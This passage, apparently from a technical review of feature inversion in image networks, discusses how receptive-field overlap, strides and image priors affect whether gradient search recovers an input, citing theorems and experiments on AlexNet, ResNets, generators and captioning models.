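| 0.1 | 2 | 0.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2 | no spurious minimum | – |

Overlap thus removes the ambiguity in this example, but weak coupling turns two of the former answers into spurious minima. Strong coupling removes those minima too. The weakest coupling is the most awkward for a researcher because the stuck search ends closer to the target at c = 0.1 than at c = 0.5, which makes its failure easier to overlook, and it would have to climb much further to escape.

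The effect grows with the number of pixels. A row of ten pixels with no shared units has 1,024 exact answers. If every pair of neighbours shares a very weakly weighted unit, all but two of those answers become spurious minima, and a random start almost always ends in one. Each pixel still keeps the sign it started with, so the search behaves almost as before, but most of the points where it ends are no longer exact answers.

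Some ambiguity remains however strong the coupling is, because changing the sign of every pixel leaves all the responses the same. The threshold of 2/3 is specific to this example, and a longer row or a different kind of unit could have another threshold or none. In a real layer, the coupling c depends on the stride, the number of channels and the trained weights. Even a stride of 1 does not guarantee strong enough coupling, as the convolutional white image problem shows for activation maximisation.

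### Overlap when learning a filter

The best-known theorem about overlap and gradient descent concerns learning weights. In *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2017) study a network that applies one filter to k patches of the input, passes each result through a ReLU and outputs the average. They label random inputs using a copy of the network with a hidden "true" filter, then try to recover that filter from the labels by gradient descent.

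If the patches do not overlap and the inputs are independent Gaussian noise, gradient descent almost always succeeds. With a suitable step size, every step turns the learned filter towards the true one. The search could otherwise stop only at a maximum at zero or at a saddle point directly opposite the true filter, and a random start avoids both with high probability.

This guarantee fails when receptive fields overlap. Brutzkus and Globerson consider a filter with two weights and a stride of 1, where the true filter is (−1, 1) or a multiple of it. If the first weight starts positive and the second negative, they keep those signs at every step, provided the step size is below 1/3. A random start has these signs with probability 1/4, so gradient descent gets stuck with probability at least 1/4.

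A reversed filter does so well because its output is close to the true filter's. The true filter averages ReLU(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) over the row, and the reversed filter (1, −1) averages ReLU(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁). Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the two outputs differ by the average of xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ. All inputs except the first and last cancel in that average, leaving (x_last − x_first)/k. The mean squared difference is therefore 2/k², compared with 2/k without overlap, where no inputs cancel.

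For k = 4, the reversed filter has an error of 0.125 with overlap and 0.5 without it. The best filter in the region where the search gets stuck is a slightly shorter version of the reversed one and has an error of about 0.115. A filter of zeros would have an error of 0.41. With 100 patches, the error of the reversed filter falls to 0.0002, so it would be hard to tell from the loss that the filter is backwards.

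Restarts worked well in Brutzkus and Globerson's experiments. They tried more than 1,200 true filters with various widths and amounts of overlap, and in every case at least 1 in 17 random starts led to the right filter. At a rate of 1 in 17, 50 random starts would all miss it about 5% of the time.

Brutzkus and Globerson also prove that, even without overlap, learning the filter is NP-complete if the inputs can follow any distribution, so probably no efficient method solves every case. A variant of gradient descent got stuck on 800 specially constructed examples with non-overlapping patches, but it recovered the same filter from 800 Gaussian examples.

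Filters can still be learned when patches overlap. Goel, Klivans and Meka (2018), in *Learning One Convolutional Layer with Overlapping Patches*, prove that the Convotron algorithm recovers the filter for the usual patch layouts, with or without overlap, if the inputs have a symmetric distribution and meet some mild conditions. Convotron starts from zero and uses the ordinary gradient, except that every ReLU passes the error back whether it is on or off. ProxyGrad makes the same change when its backward slope is 1. *Improved Learning of One-hidden-layer Convolutional Neural Networks with Overlaps* (2018) gives an algorithm that also learns the output layer's weights. The failure with a probability of 1/4 therefore comes from combining overlap with ordinary gradient descent.

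For a single unit and a single patch, weights and inputs play the same role, because the total w · x does not change if one swaps them. With several patches the analogy weakens in three ways:

- All patches share one filter, so learning it never splits into separate problems, even without overlap. An input search without overlap does split.
- Brutzkus and Globerson average the error over endless random inputs and observe only the average of the units. Feature inversion has one target but observes every unit separately.
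- Their filters have few weights, so a few dozen restarts are enough. Restarts help much less with the thousands of pixels in an image.

The theorem shows that overlap can make gradient descent fail on a simple ReLU network that it could learn without overlap. It does not imply that an input search fails a quarter of the time, or at any other rate.

### Checkerboard gradients

Overlap also affects how quickly different pixels change. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of contributions from all the units whose filters cover it. If a filter of width 3 moves two pixels at a time, the pixels in a row alternate between one covering unit and two. In an image, the counts for rows and columns multiply, so some pixels have four covering units and others only one.

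*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes this uneven overlap, which occurs whenever the stride does not divide the filter width. The paper mainly concerns networks that generate images with transposed convolutions, layers in which each point of a small grid adds a patch to a larger one. The backward pass of an ordinary convolution is also a transposed convolution, as *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) explains, so the same checkerboard pattern can appear in the gradient.

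Covering every pixel equally often does not always prevent it. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with no overlap at all, a 2×2 filter with a stride of 2 and the weights

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 |

Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed responses is 1 at three pixels in every block of four and −1 at the other. A stride of 1 would increase the overlap and remove this pattern away from the border, because each pixel there would be multiplied by all four weights and have a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

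In the extreme case, a 1×1 filter with a stride of 2 uses one pixel in four and sends no gradient to the other three. ResNets contain such filters, as Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) note in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, but wider filters run alongside them and reach the remaining pixels.

Max pooling also makes gradients uneven. It keeps only the largest response in each small window, so the whole gradient goes to that response. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that max pooling increased the fine-grained part of the gradient in a ResNet50, and that replacing it with average pooling removed much of the effect. *Feature Visualization* also attributes an important part of the fine patterns in synthetic images to strides and pooling, but says that the cause of these patterns is not fully understood.

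The effect of a checkerboard gradient on the result depends on the objective. The gradient is correct, since the response is more sensitive to some pixels than to others. If the response is a weighted sum of the pixels, the best image of a fixed norm has the same pattern as the gradient. A checkerboard in the gradient is then part of the true maximum, which is an unrepresentative optimum, and a better search would not remove it.

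In inversion, the original photograph matches the target and has no checkerboard. If the target determines every pixel, uneven gradients only slow the search, and a checkerboard in an unfinished image may fade with more steps. But if the layer does not use some pixels, their starting noise never changes. The search can then reach zero error and still leave a regular grid of noise, which is a case of ambiguity.

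Odena and colleagues show two comparisons that support this account. DeepDream, a program that amplifies the patterns a network responds to in an image, produced severe artifacts when the network always processed the image at the same position. Shifting the image slightly at each step reduced them, because the high and low points of the gradient then fell on different pixels. (Searching over spatial frequencies instead of pixels is another way to deal with fine patterns.)

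The other comparison involved generators, which learn to make images by following the gradient of a second network that scores them. The images showed a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the scoring network's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild one when that layer was an ordinary convolution. This is direct evidence that a stride can produce a pattern in images through the gradient, although these images came from a trained generator and not from an input search.

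### Experiments that vary stride or filter width

A literature search found no experiment that changes the stride or filter width of a trained network and then measures how often feature inversion reaches its target. How overlap affects the rate at which inversion fails in trained networks therefore appears to be unmeasured.

In the closest test, Herdt and colleagues inverted two versions of a ResNet34 by gradient descent without an image prior. One version downsampled its features with the usual strided convolutions, and the other used bilinear downsampling, which averages neighbouring values. The reconstruction from the strided network was noisier. But both networks had random weights, and the comparison consists of example images, with no measure of error.

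Their main experiment, on a trained ResNet50, gives indirect evidence that strides affect inversions. It compared unpenalised gradient descent with a method that passes the layer's responses to an image generator. To judge a reconstruction, Herdt and colleagues fed it and the original photograph to another network and measured how similar the responses were, with 1 as a perfect score. For photographs of animal faces and an early layer, the average scores were:

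| Judging network | Gradient descent | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (strided convolutions) | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| VGG19 (max pooling) | 0.722 | 0.801 |

Gradient descent did better only when the judging network had strided convolutions like those of the inverted one. This would make sense if gradient descent's images contained noise that strided networks largely ignore. However, a ResNet34 resembles a ResNet50 in many other ways, so the strides may not be the only reason.

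*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) reports an experiment that trained AlexNet's layers together with a second network that rebuilds the image from them. The error was quite high for the first layer and lowest for the fourth. The paper suggests that stride is partly responsible here too, because the first layer loses much information through its stride of 4 and its max pooling. This could explain the high error at the first layer but not the lower error at the fourth, whose input has already passed through the same stride and pooling. Because the experiment trained the two networks together, it doesn't show how much of an image one can recover from each layer of an ordinary trained network.

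*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) varies the filter width, but it rebuilds training images from a network's weights, not its responses. The networks had one convolutional layer and were trained on 500 photographs of 32×32 pixels. Fewer images could be rebuilt as the filters became wider, and at many middle widths none could. The number rose again as the width approached 32, where a single filter position covers the whole image, so there is no overlap. The paper does not explain the drop at middle widths.

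Researchers could test the effect of overlap by varying a classifier's stride and adjusting the number of filters so that each network has the same number of responses per pixel, as Schultz and colleagues did for sparse coding. Without that adjustment, a shorter stride would add equations as well as change the coupling between pixels and even out the gradient, so the cause of any difference would be unclear. They could then invert the same photographs from several starting points and record how often the error reaches zero. Training would still produce different weights at each stride, so they would also need several trained copies of each network to separate the effect of overlap from chance differences between them.

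## When is the search guaranteed to succeed?

In the two-pixel example, almost every search succeeds if the coupling is strong, but many fail if it is weak. Guaranteeing success for a larger network requires proving that the target determines the input and that the search won't get trapped before reaching it. Without the first condition, even a perfect search may return a different preimage.

Most of the proofs concern generators, networks that turn a short list of numbers, called the code, into an image. Inverting a generator means finding the code that produces a given image. The search works as in feature inversion, except that it adjusts the code instead of a photograph and tries to match the image instead of a layer's response. The proofs usually assume that the generator produced the image, so an exact answer exists.

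### One ReLU layer

A single ReLU layer is easy to invert exactly, even with trained weights. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, write the target t as a list of linear conditions on the input z, with an equation for each unit that is on and an inequality for each unit that is off:

wᵢ · z + bᵢ = tᵢ if tᵢ > 0, and wᵢ · z + bᵢ ≤ 0 if tᵢ = 0.

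Finding a z that meets these conditions is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Gradient descent on the squared error is not guaranteed to find one, even for the same layer. For example, a unit with a target of 3 and a total of −1 adds 9 to the squared error but nothing to the gradient.

Lifted inversion, which Wang, Valavanis and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches*, replaces the squared error with a different penalty. For a ReLU unit with total v and target t, it is

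½t² + ½ReLU(v)² − tv.

This penalty is zero when ReLU(v) = t and positive otherwise. Its slope is ReLU(v) − t, so a unit with v = −1 and t = 3 has a slope of −3, and the search raises the unit's total. Convotron likewise passes errors back through ReLUs that are off. The penalty is also convex, so it has no spurious minima, and it stays convex when a convex image prior is added. Wang and colleagues also summarise a proof that the solution approaches the true input as the noise in the targets shrinks, provided that the prior's weight falls at a suitable rate and the input meets a technical condition.

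Neither method can pick out the original input if the layer's output has several preimages. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) works out when there is only one. For a layer with n inputs, an output has a single preimage if the active units supply n independent equations. With fewer, the input can move in some directions without changing the active units' values. The preimages then form a bounded set only if moving far enough in any of those directions would switch on an inactive unit.

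They checked this on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, whose first layer had 3,500 units for 784 pixels. They chose that width so that roughly 784 units would be on for many of the digits. Digits that activated at least 784 units should have a single preimage. With fewer than 723 active units, the set of preimages was always unbounded, and with 723 to 783 it was only sometimes bounded. A trained layer may therefore need over four times as many units as inputs before it determines the input. In another network, with only 100 units in its first layer, they turned a 3 into a 6 and into a 4 without changing the response of any unit in that layer.

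Even a unique preimage can be hard to recover accurately. Suppose three ReLU units have the totals a, a + 0.01b and b. If a is large and b is negative, the third unit is off, and b affects the remaining outputs only through the term 0.01b. Changing b by 1 then changes the squared error by only 0.0001, so a search that stops at this error may return a very different input. Behrmann and colleagues show that ReLUs can cause this problem when they switch off a unit that responded strongly to some change in the input and the remaining units respond to that change only weakly.

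### Several layers

One could try to invert a deeper network by solving a linear program for the last layer, then for the layer before it, and so on. But if a layer has many preimages, the earlier layers may be able to produce only some of them, and solving the linear program does not determine which. If one knew which ReLUs were on, the network would be linear and the problem would be easy again. Finding this on/off pattern is hard because 100 ReLUs have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

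Lei and colleagues prove that deciding whether a target has a preimage is NP-complete for two-layer networks whose inputs are all 1 or −1, and for four-layer networks with real inputs. Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, give a construction that shows why. Let 1 stand for true and −1 for false, and take the requirement "a or b or not c". The unit

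ReLU(−a − b + c − 2)

outputs 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to violate the requirement, and 0 otherwise. A second layer adds up many such units, one for each requirement. An input that makes the sum 0 satisfies all the requirements at once, so a fast method for inverting every network of this kind would also solve every logic puzzle of this kind.

Duman Keles and Hegde show that, under a widely used conjecture about these puzzles, the worst-case time for exact inversion grows roughly as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. Ten more inputs would multiply the time by about 1,000. The worst-case time is still exponential for an approximate match, as measured by the usual squared distance. These results describe networks built to encode puzzles, so they don't establish how hard it is to invert a typical trained network.

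Lifted inversion can be extended to several layers by also treating the hidden layers' responses as unknowns and penalising mismatches between neighbouring layers. The objective is convex in each layer's response when the others are fixed, but not in all of them together. One can therefore improve the responses in turn, but Wang and colleagues describe a full convergence theory as an open question.

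### Generators with random weights

Networks with random weights are much easier to invert than the worst cases. Paul Hand and Vladislav Voroninski proved a guarantee for fully connected generators, and Ma, Ayaz and Karaman (2018) extended it to two-layer convolutional generators in *Invertibility of Convolutional Generative Networks from Partial Measurements*. Under three assumptions about the generator, Ma, Ayaz and Karaman proved that with high probability the error has a downhill direction at every code except those near the true code or one negative multiple of it. There could be a spurious minimum or a saddle near that negative multiple, but their searches never ended there.

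**Expansion.** The guarantee for gradient descent requires each layer to be larger than the one before by at least a logarithmic factor. Some expansion is needed because random weights centred on zero turn off about half the ReLUs, so a layer needs at least twice as many units as inputs to supply enough equations. Lei and colleagues show that a factor of 2.1 is enough when the layers are solved one at a time. With a code of 100 numbers, the first layer then has 210 units, about 105 of them on. The logarithmic factor therefore comes from the analysis of gradient descent and is not needed to make the answer unique.

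**Gaussian filters.** The weights must be independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. This ensures that a layer does not give the same response to two codes that point in different directions. When Ma and colleagues instead drew the weights uniformly between 0 and 1, a whole region of codes gave the same output. This happens because, if every weight is positive and there are no constant terms, any code made up of negative numbers switches off every unit. They also found that the weights of trained generators roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero. This is weak support for the assumption, because the proof also needs the weights to be independent, which their distribution cannot show. Shuffling the weights of a trained filter would destroy the pattern it had learned but leave their distribution unchanged.

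The theorem assumes that the stride equals the filter width, so the patches that a layer writes into the next one do not overlap, and each position in the code controls its own block of the image. This lets Ma and colleagues rearrange the weights into blocks of independent random numbers, but it leaves out the coupling that overlap creates. They expect that further analysis could remove this assumption. In a test with overlapping patches (filters 5 wide and a stride of 3), the error surface for a code of two numbers had only one minimum.

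Ma and colleagues also inverted trained generators of handwritten digits and faces. The theorem does not cover these generators because they have four layers. Gradient descent still recovered the codes perfectly in the examples they show, even with half of the image hidden.

### Counting the active units

*When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (Aberdam, Simon and Elad, 2020) gives a condition for a unique answer that applies to any weights. It depends on how many units are active, not on how many the layer contains. Suppose two hidden responses, each with at most s active units, produce the same response in the next layer. Their difference has at most 2s non-zero entries, and the weights of the next layer's active units map it to zero. If every set of 2s columns in that part of the weight matrix is linearly independent, the difference must be zero, so the two responses are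 identical.

If the weights are random, the number of active units must roughly double from layer to layer, and the first hidden layer needs at least as many active units as the code has numbers. For a code of 100 numbers and two hidden layers, 100 active units in the first layer, 200 in the second and an image of 400 pixels would be enough. The guarantee covers only answers that meet these limits on active units, so it does not rule out other answers with more active units. For trained weights, the condition is impractical to check directly because it involves every possible set of active units of a given size.

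Aberdam and colleagues tested the condition on random generators that output 625-pixel images. Each generator had one hidden layer of 50 to 1,000 units, about half of them active. They compared gradient descent with methods that first search for a hidden response that has few active units and would produce the image, then search for the code that would produce that response.

| Size of the hidden layer | Gradient descent | Layer by layer |
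|---|---|---|
| Fewer active units than numbers in the code | fails | recovers the hidden response but not the code |
| Intermediate | succeeds | succeeds |
| Much larger than the image | succeeds | fails |

When the hidden layer is too small, ambiguity explains why no method finds the original code. It cannot explain why gradient descent also reproduced the hidden response and the image poorly, because every exact preimage would reproduce both. The search must therefore have failed in some of those runs. When the hidden layer is much larger than the image, the layer-by-layer methods have to find more hidden values than there are pixels, while gradient descent searches only for the 100 or 200 numbers of the code, which the image still determines.

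The same experiment corrects an earlier suggestion, by Lei and colleagues among others, that gradient descent fails when the code is large. According to Aberdam and colleagues, this holds only if the hidden layer stays the same size. A code of 100 numbers needs a hidden layer of about 200 units and a code of 200 needs about 400, so success depends on the ratio of hidden layer size to code size.

Gradient descent was still unreliable on a trained generator that met this ratio. Aberdam and colleagues trained a fully connected network to produce digits, with layers of 20, 128, 392 and 784 units. On 512 images generated by the network, gradient descent often failed badly even to reproduce the image after 10,000 steps. Their layer-by-layer method did almost as well as a method that was given the active units in advance. The information needed to find the code was therefore available, so gradient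 descent did poorly because its search failed.

It is not clear why Ma and colleagues had so much more success with their trained digit generator. Their generator was convolutional, used leaky ReLUs instead of ReLUs, and had a code of only 10 numbers. They also used a different version of gradient descent. They show selected examples and do not report a success rate.

### A threshold in phase retrieval

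Gradient descent can fail even when the target determines the answer. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) studies this in phase retrieval, where the task is to recover N hidden numbers from the squares of random weighted sums of them. As in the two-pixel example, squaring hides the signs. The number of sums per unknown is α. Each sum equals y for the hidden numbers and ŷ for the current guess, and the error is the total of (ŷ² − y²)² over all the sums.

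In theory, an α just above 1 is enough to determine the hidden list, apart from its overall sign. A specialised algorithm is thought to find it once α exceeds about 1.13, but gradient descent needs many more sums. In simulations with 16,384 unknowns, gradient descent got stuck at α = 6, succeeded in only some runs at α = 12, and quickly reached zero error at α = 18 and 24.

The reason lies in the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives the curvature of the error in every direction. If any direction curves downwards, the point is a saddle and not a minimum. Each sum contributes curvature along its own list of random weights, in proportion to

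3ŷ² − y².

This is negative when the sum is large for the hidden list but small for the current guess. A sum is large for the hidden list when its weights point roughly towards that list or directly away from it, so the downward contributions tend to line up with the direction of the answer. With few sums, random variation outweighs this tendency and the trap is a real minimum, but with enough sums the loss curves downwards in the direction of the answer and the trap becomes a saddle.

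Sarao Mannelli and colleagues observed this in their simulations. The error first levelled off at the height of the traps, then fell to zero as the search moved along the new direction.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues calculate a threshold of α ≈ 13.8, but the calculation uses an approximate method from statistical physics and is not a proof. In other simulations with up to 8,192 unknowns, many runs succeeded at α below about 7, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They conjecture that a fixed number of sums per unknown is enough, whereas earlier proofs required that number to grow with the logarithm of N.

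### From generators to recognition networks

People who interpret networks usually invert a trained classifier. Unlike these generators, a classifier has non-random weights and discards information rather than expanding it. Its early layers can still be wider than the image, so the conditions for a unique preimage may hold there. These theorems cover only matching a target, so they offer no guarantee for activation maximisation.

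Losing uniqueness does not necessarily make the search harder. The search succeeds if it reaches any preimage, so it has more ways to succeed when a response has many preimages, as in the two-pixel example without coupling. The theorems for random generators do not apply to classifiers, so they do not predict that inverting one will fail. The failures on a trained digit generator show that expansion alone cannot replace the assumption of random weights.

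The one-layer results carry over best because they hold for any weights, including those of a convolutional layer with overlapping receptive fields. For the first layer of a classifier, a linear program finds an exact preimage, and counting the independent equations shows whether that preimage is unique. For a later layer, the linear program recovers a response of the layer below, but there may be no image that produces that response.

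The count of active units is useful mainly as a warning. Deep in a classifier, this count usually falls from layer to layer instead of doubling as the guarantee requires, so ambiguity is likely there. The phase-retrieval result supports the idea that extra responses per pixel can remove traps, but its threshold does not translate into a stride or a number of channels because it assumes independent random sums, whereas neighbouring units in a convolutional layer apply the same filter to overlapping patches. The hardness results cover both classifiers and generators, since both are ReLU networks. They make it very unlikely that any fast method can invert every classifier, but a particular photograph may still be easy to recover.

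In the experiment closest to feature inversion, Wang and colleagues applied lifted inversion to a trained network that compresses digits from 784 pixels to 392 numbers. Its two convolutional layers have 4×4 filters and a stride of 2, so their receptive fields overlap. They added noise to the 392 numbers and recovered recognisable digits. But 392 numbers cannot determine 784 arbitrary pixel values, so part of each reconstruction had to come from the image prior, which favours flat areas with sharp edges. They chose the strength of the prior by eye and showed five digits for each network. They did not report how closely the reconstructions matched the target or how ordinary gradient descent would have performed.

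## When inversion of a trained network gives a poor image, did the search fail?

Wang and colleagues recovered recognisable digits but did not report how closely the digits' features matched the target features. Without that measurement, a poor image has two possible explanations. The search may have ended far from the target, or it may have found an image that matches the target but looks different from the original, because the layer hardly distinguishes the two. In the trained image classifiers where researchers have measured the match, searches from deep layers usually came fairly close to the target, so lost information probably explains most of the poor images. But the matches were not exact, and the search probably caused some of the remaining error.

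### Feature error, image distance and restarts

Three measurements help distinguish the two explanations. The feature error is the distance between the layer's response to the found image and the target response. The image distance is the pixel distance between the found image and the original. The third measurement is how much both distances vary when the search is restarted from different starting images.

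The two-pixel unit f = ReLU(2a − b − 1) shows why image distance is not enough to determine whether the search failed. The original image, a = 2 and b = 0, gives the target output of 3.

| Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Squared feature error | Distance to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.8, −0.4) | 0 | 0.45 |
| (0, −3) | (0.4, −3.2) | 0 | 3.58 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 | 2.00 |

The search from (0, 0) never moved, yet it ended closer to the original image than the successful search from (0, −3). We can detect this failure only from the feature error. Once the feature error is small, the image distance is useful for showing how much the response leaves undetermined.

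For a target recorded from a real photograph, the likely explanations are as follows:

| Feature error | Found images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Close to the original | The search succeeded and the layer preserves the image |
| Near zero | Far from the original and from each other | Ambiguity |
| Well above zero, different for each start | Any | At least some searches failed |
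| Well above zero, the same for each start | Any | The prior prevents a match, or all the searches failed equally |

Running the search again without the prior helps to separate the two explanations in the last row.

Judging whether the feature error is near zero requires a scale, and the size of the target response can be a misleading one. Suppose two different photographs produce the responses (100, 1) and (100, −1). The squared distance between them is 4, which is only 0.04% of the squared size of either response. A search that ended at the wrong photograph's response would therefore seem to have matched the target almost perfectly. Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided this problem in their first paper by dividing the feature error by the average distance between the responses to different photographs. An error of 100% then means that the found image's response is as far from the target as a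 typical unrelated photograph's response.

### Reconstruction errors in AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 photographs that the network had not seen in training. Their prior penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. They tried three weights for it and chose one for each layer, partly by the error and partly by how the images looked. The average errors at the chosen weights included these:

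| Layer | Weight of the prior | Feature error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 0.5 | 10.0% |
| Pooling 1 | 0.5 | 21.9% |
| Convolution 2 | 0.5 | 12.4% |
| Convolution 3 | 5 | 14.4% |
| Convolution 4 | 5 | 13.3% |
| Convolution 5 | 50 | 25.7% |
| Fully connected 6 | 50 | 18.6% |
| Fully connected 7 | 50 | 17.1% |
| Fully connected 8 | 50 | 8.5% |

(Each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from the whole of the layer before.)

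Worse images did not consistently have larger errors. Inverting convolution 1 gave an almost perfect copy of the photograph and inverting the last layer gave a jumble of parts, yet the last layer's error was slightly smaller. If search failure were the main reason deep layers give poor images, we would expect those layers to have the largest errors.

The prior accounts for much of the error at convolution 5, where its weight rises tenfold. With the weakest prior, nearly all layers from the second pooling layer onwards had errors between 10% and 17%. The strongest prior raised the error most in the early layers, to about 40% in some of them.

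Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted larger errors in the deep layers because the images were easier to recognise. With a much weaker prior, the search still matched the deep-layer features very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones. These layers therefore respond in nearly the same way to the photograph and to images that look nothing like it. Because of this ambiguity, the prior determines which of the many matching images the search returns.

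For their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi asked 13 people which of two reconstructions was easier to understand. The reconstructions came from four layers and used no prior, a weak prior or a strong prior. People preferred at least a weak prior for every layer, and a strong one for the deepest. A researcher who chooses the most recognisable image may therefore choose one that matches the target less well.

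The inversion method did cause poor images for HOG, an older way of describing an image by its edge directions. An earlier program, HOGgle, had learned to turn HOG descriptions into images, with an average error of 66%. Gradient descent with a prior reduced this to 28% and produced more detailed images from the same descriptions. HOGgle's images had therefore made HOG seem to discard more information than it does.

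Mahendran and Vedaldi then modified HOG to share each edge between neighbouring ranges of directions, instead of assigning it to a single range as the standard version does. This lowered the error from 28% to 11%. A likely reason for the higher error is that the standard version gives the search no gradient for rotating an edge into the right range. Lost information is an unlikely one, because the original photograph matches its own description perfectly in both versions.

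### What the restarts showed

The 2016 paper measured error differently, as the squared distance divided by the squared size of the target. When the match had enough weight relative to the prior, the error stayed between 10% and 20%, even in the deepest layers of AlexNet. To check for spurious local optima, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 24 photographs from 24 starting images each. For all but the strongest prior, the standard deviation of the errors for a single photograph was about 0.02 or less. They concluded that the differences between reconstructions reflect genuine ambiguity rather than searches stuck at poor optima.

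The restarts only partly support this conclusion, because searches from different starting points can all fail equally, as they do in the white image problem with 2ⁿ local maxima. The errors also varied more with the strongest prior, which Mahendran and Vedaldi recommend for the deepest layers.

For those layers they instead checked whether AlexNet assigned the reconstruction to the same class as the photograph. With a suitable prior, it did in more than 80% of cases for most layers. This is a much looser test than the feature error, since very different images can belong to the same class.

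The objective itself suggests that some search failure remained. In the 2016 version the search minimises

R(x) + C · (feature error),

where R(x) consists of two penalties, each scaled to be about 1 for a reasonable image. Mahendran and Vedaldi set C to 300 for the early layers of AlexNet. An error of 0.1, the bottom of their range, would then add 30 to the objective. The original photograph has no feature error, so its total would be only about 2. A search that ended near 30 would have missed a much better image.

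This estimate is rough, because a photograph with strong contrast can have much larger penalties or exceed the limit on brightness. But it suggests the prior alone cannot explain the remaining error. The search ran for only 300 to 350 steps, so slow progress may explain the rest. If so, the search fell short in the early layers, where the images look best.

The ambiguity can show what information a layer discards. In reconstructions from a late layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph, and the patches in a piece of abstract art were about 70% larger. Some reconstructions contained several copies of an object. Since the network responds to these images in much the same way as to the originals, the layer seems to keep little information about size, position and number.

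### A better match and a worse image

A single-author technical report, Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, followed both distances during the search. With x₀ for the original image and x for the found one, they are

feature distance = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖ and image distance = ‖x − x₀‖.

For comparison, Badger added faint random noise to the original, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and measured how far this moved the layer's response. An image found by the search counted as a good match if its response was closer to the target than the noisy copy's was. The search minimised the sum of absolute differences, but Badger measured closeness by Euclidean distance so that the test would not favour the quantity being minimised.

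In two layers of a ResNet50 with random weights, every reconstruction passed this test, including those that looked poor. The same layers of a smaller and a larger ResNet gave the same result. Badger then ran the search for longer. In an early stage of the network, the feature distance shrank exponentially while the image distance grew. The two distances moved in opposite directions even more clearly in the last stage. If the search had stalled, the feature distance would have levelled off. Badger concluded that many inputs produce nearly the same response and that the search was approaching one other than the original image.

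Tests on simpler networks without ReLUs, where the number of preimages is easier to determine, confirm that comparing feature distance with image distance works. These networks had 2,523 inputs and a first hidden layer of varying width. With 1,000 or 2,000 units in that layer, the feature distance approached zero but the image distance did not. With more units than inputs, both distances approached zero.

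A search can also be unfinished even when the feature distance is small. Badger made the simple networks deeper while keeping every layer wide enough to preserve the input. The deeper networks gave worse images after a fixed number of steps, but many more steps recovered the original well. In these networks, a tiny change in the output can correspond to a huge change in the input. When Badger added noise of size 0.001 to the output of a three-layer network and inverted the noisy output exactly, nearly all the resulting inputs were over a million times farther from the original input than the noisy output was from the original output.

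Badger argues that this sensitivity cannot fully explain the ResNet results, because it would slow the search but not make the image distance grow. In a network without ReLUs, Badger's objective is convex, so a short enough step always brings the image closer to every exact preimage, including the original. Yet the image distance grew slightly even in the narrow networks of this kind, probably because the steps were too long, so the growth in ResNets is weaker evidence for ambiguity than it seems. Better evidence is that the image distance stays large while the feature distance approaches zero.

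Whether two images produce exactly the same response or nearly the same one often matters little for interpretation, because in both cases the layer hardly reacts to the difference between them. It matters more for claims about lost information, since a more precise search could recover details that only slightly affect the layer's response.

Badger has less evidence for trained networks. Most of the distance measurements come from networks with random weights. The only ones for a trained ResNet50 come from a supplementary test of its last stage, which also pointed to ambiguity. When a photograph of a dalmatian was reconstructed from the trained network, the first three stages preserved the exact pattern of spots, while the last two produced a dog with different spots. With random weights, the spots disappeared at the fourth stage. Training may therefore lead the late stages to encode that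 the coat is spotted, but not where the spots are.

In another experiment, removing the prior helped find the cause of a poor image. Badger trained a ResNet50 on random noise with random labels and then inverted its response to a photograph of a Tesla coil. When the search blurred the image after every step, the feature distance stopped falling before it became very small. Without the blur, the distance kept falling, but the images looked much the same. The blur had prevented a close match, but it was not the main reason the image was poor.

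### Matching a caption

*Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces* (Park, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in networks that connect images with text. Park started from noise and adjusted the image to make BLIP, a captioning network, describe it as "a red apple on a wooden table". BLIP produced this caption within 100 steps and still produced it after 10,000, but the image remained incoherent.

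Although the paper's subtitle refers to the limitations of optimisation, the search met the objective Park set. Park attributes the poor images to the networks' internal representations, which he says lack the structure needed for a meaningful inverse. The BLIP result can be explained more narrowly. A seven-word caption describes countless photographs of apples, and BLIP also assigns it to images that look like noise. Park's search used no image prior that would favour the photographs, so it was likely to produce an incoherent image even if BLIP represents apples well.

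The reverse experiment is harder to interpret. Using Flux.1-dev, a network that generates images from text, Park adjusted the numbers that represent the text until the output resembled a target image. He then looked up the vocabulary entry closest to each of ten parts of this text representation. The entries, which included "purposes", "Protocol" and "father", made no sense together.

However, half of these ten entries were the same after 200 steps as at the random start. The cosine similarity to the closest entry also stayed between about 0.06 and 0.08. Each part is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a random list of that length would have roughly this similarity to the closest of tens of thousands of entries. The nonsense words therefore mostly reflect the random start. They don't show whether the search failed or whether many text representations produce similar images. We would need the remaining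 error in the image to distinguish these explanations.

### Similar features from different images

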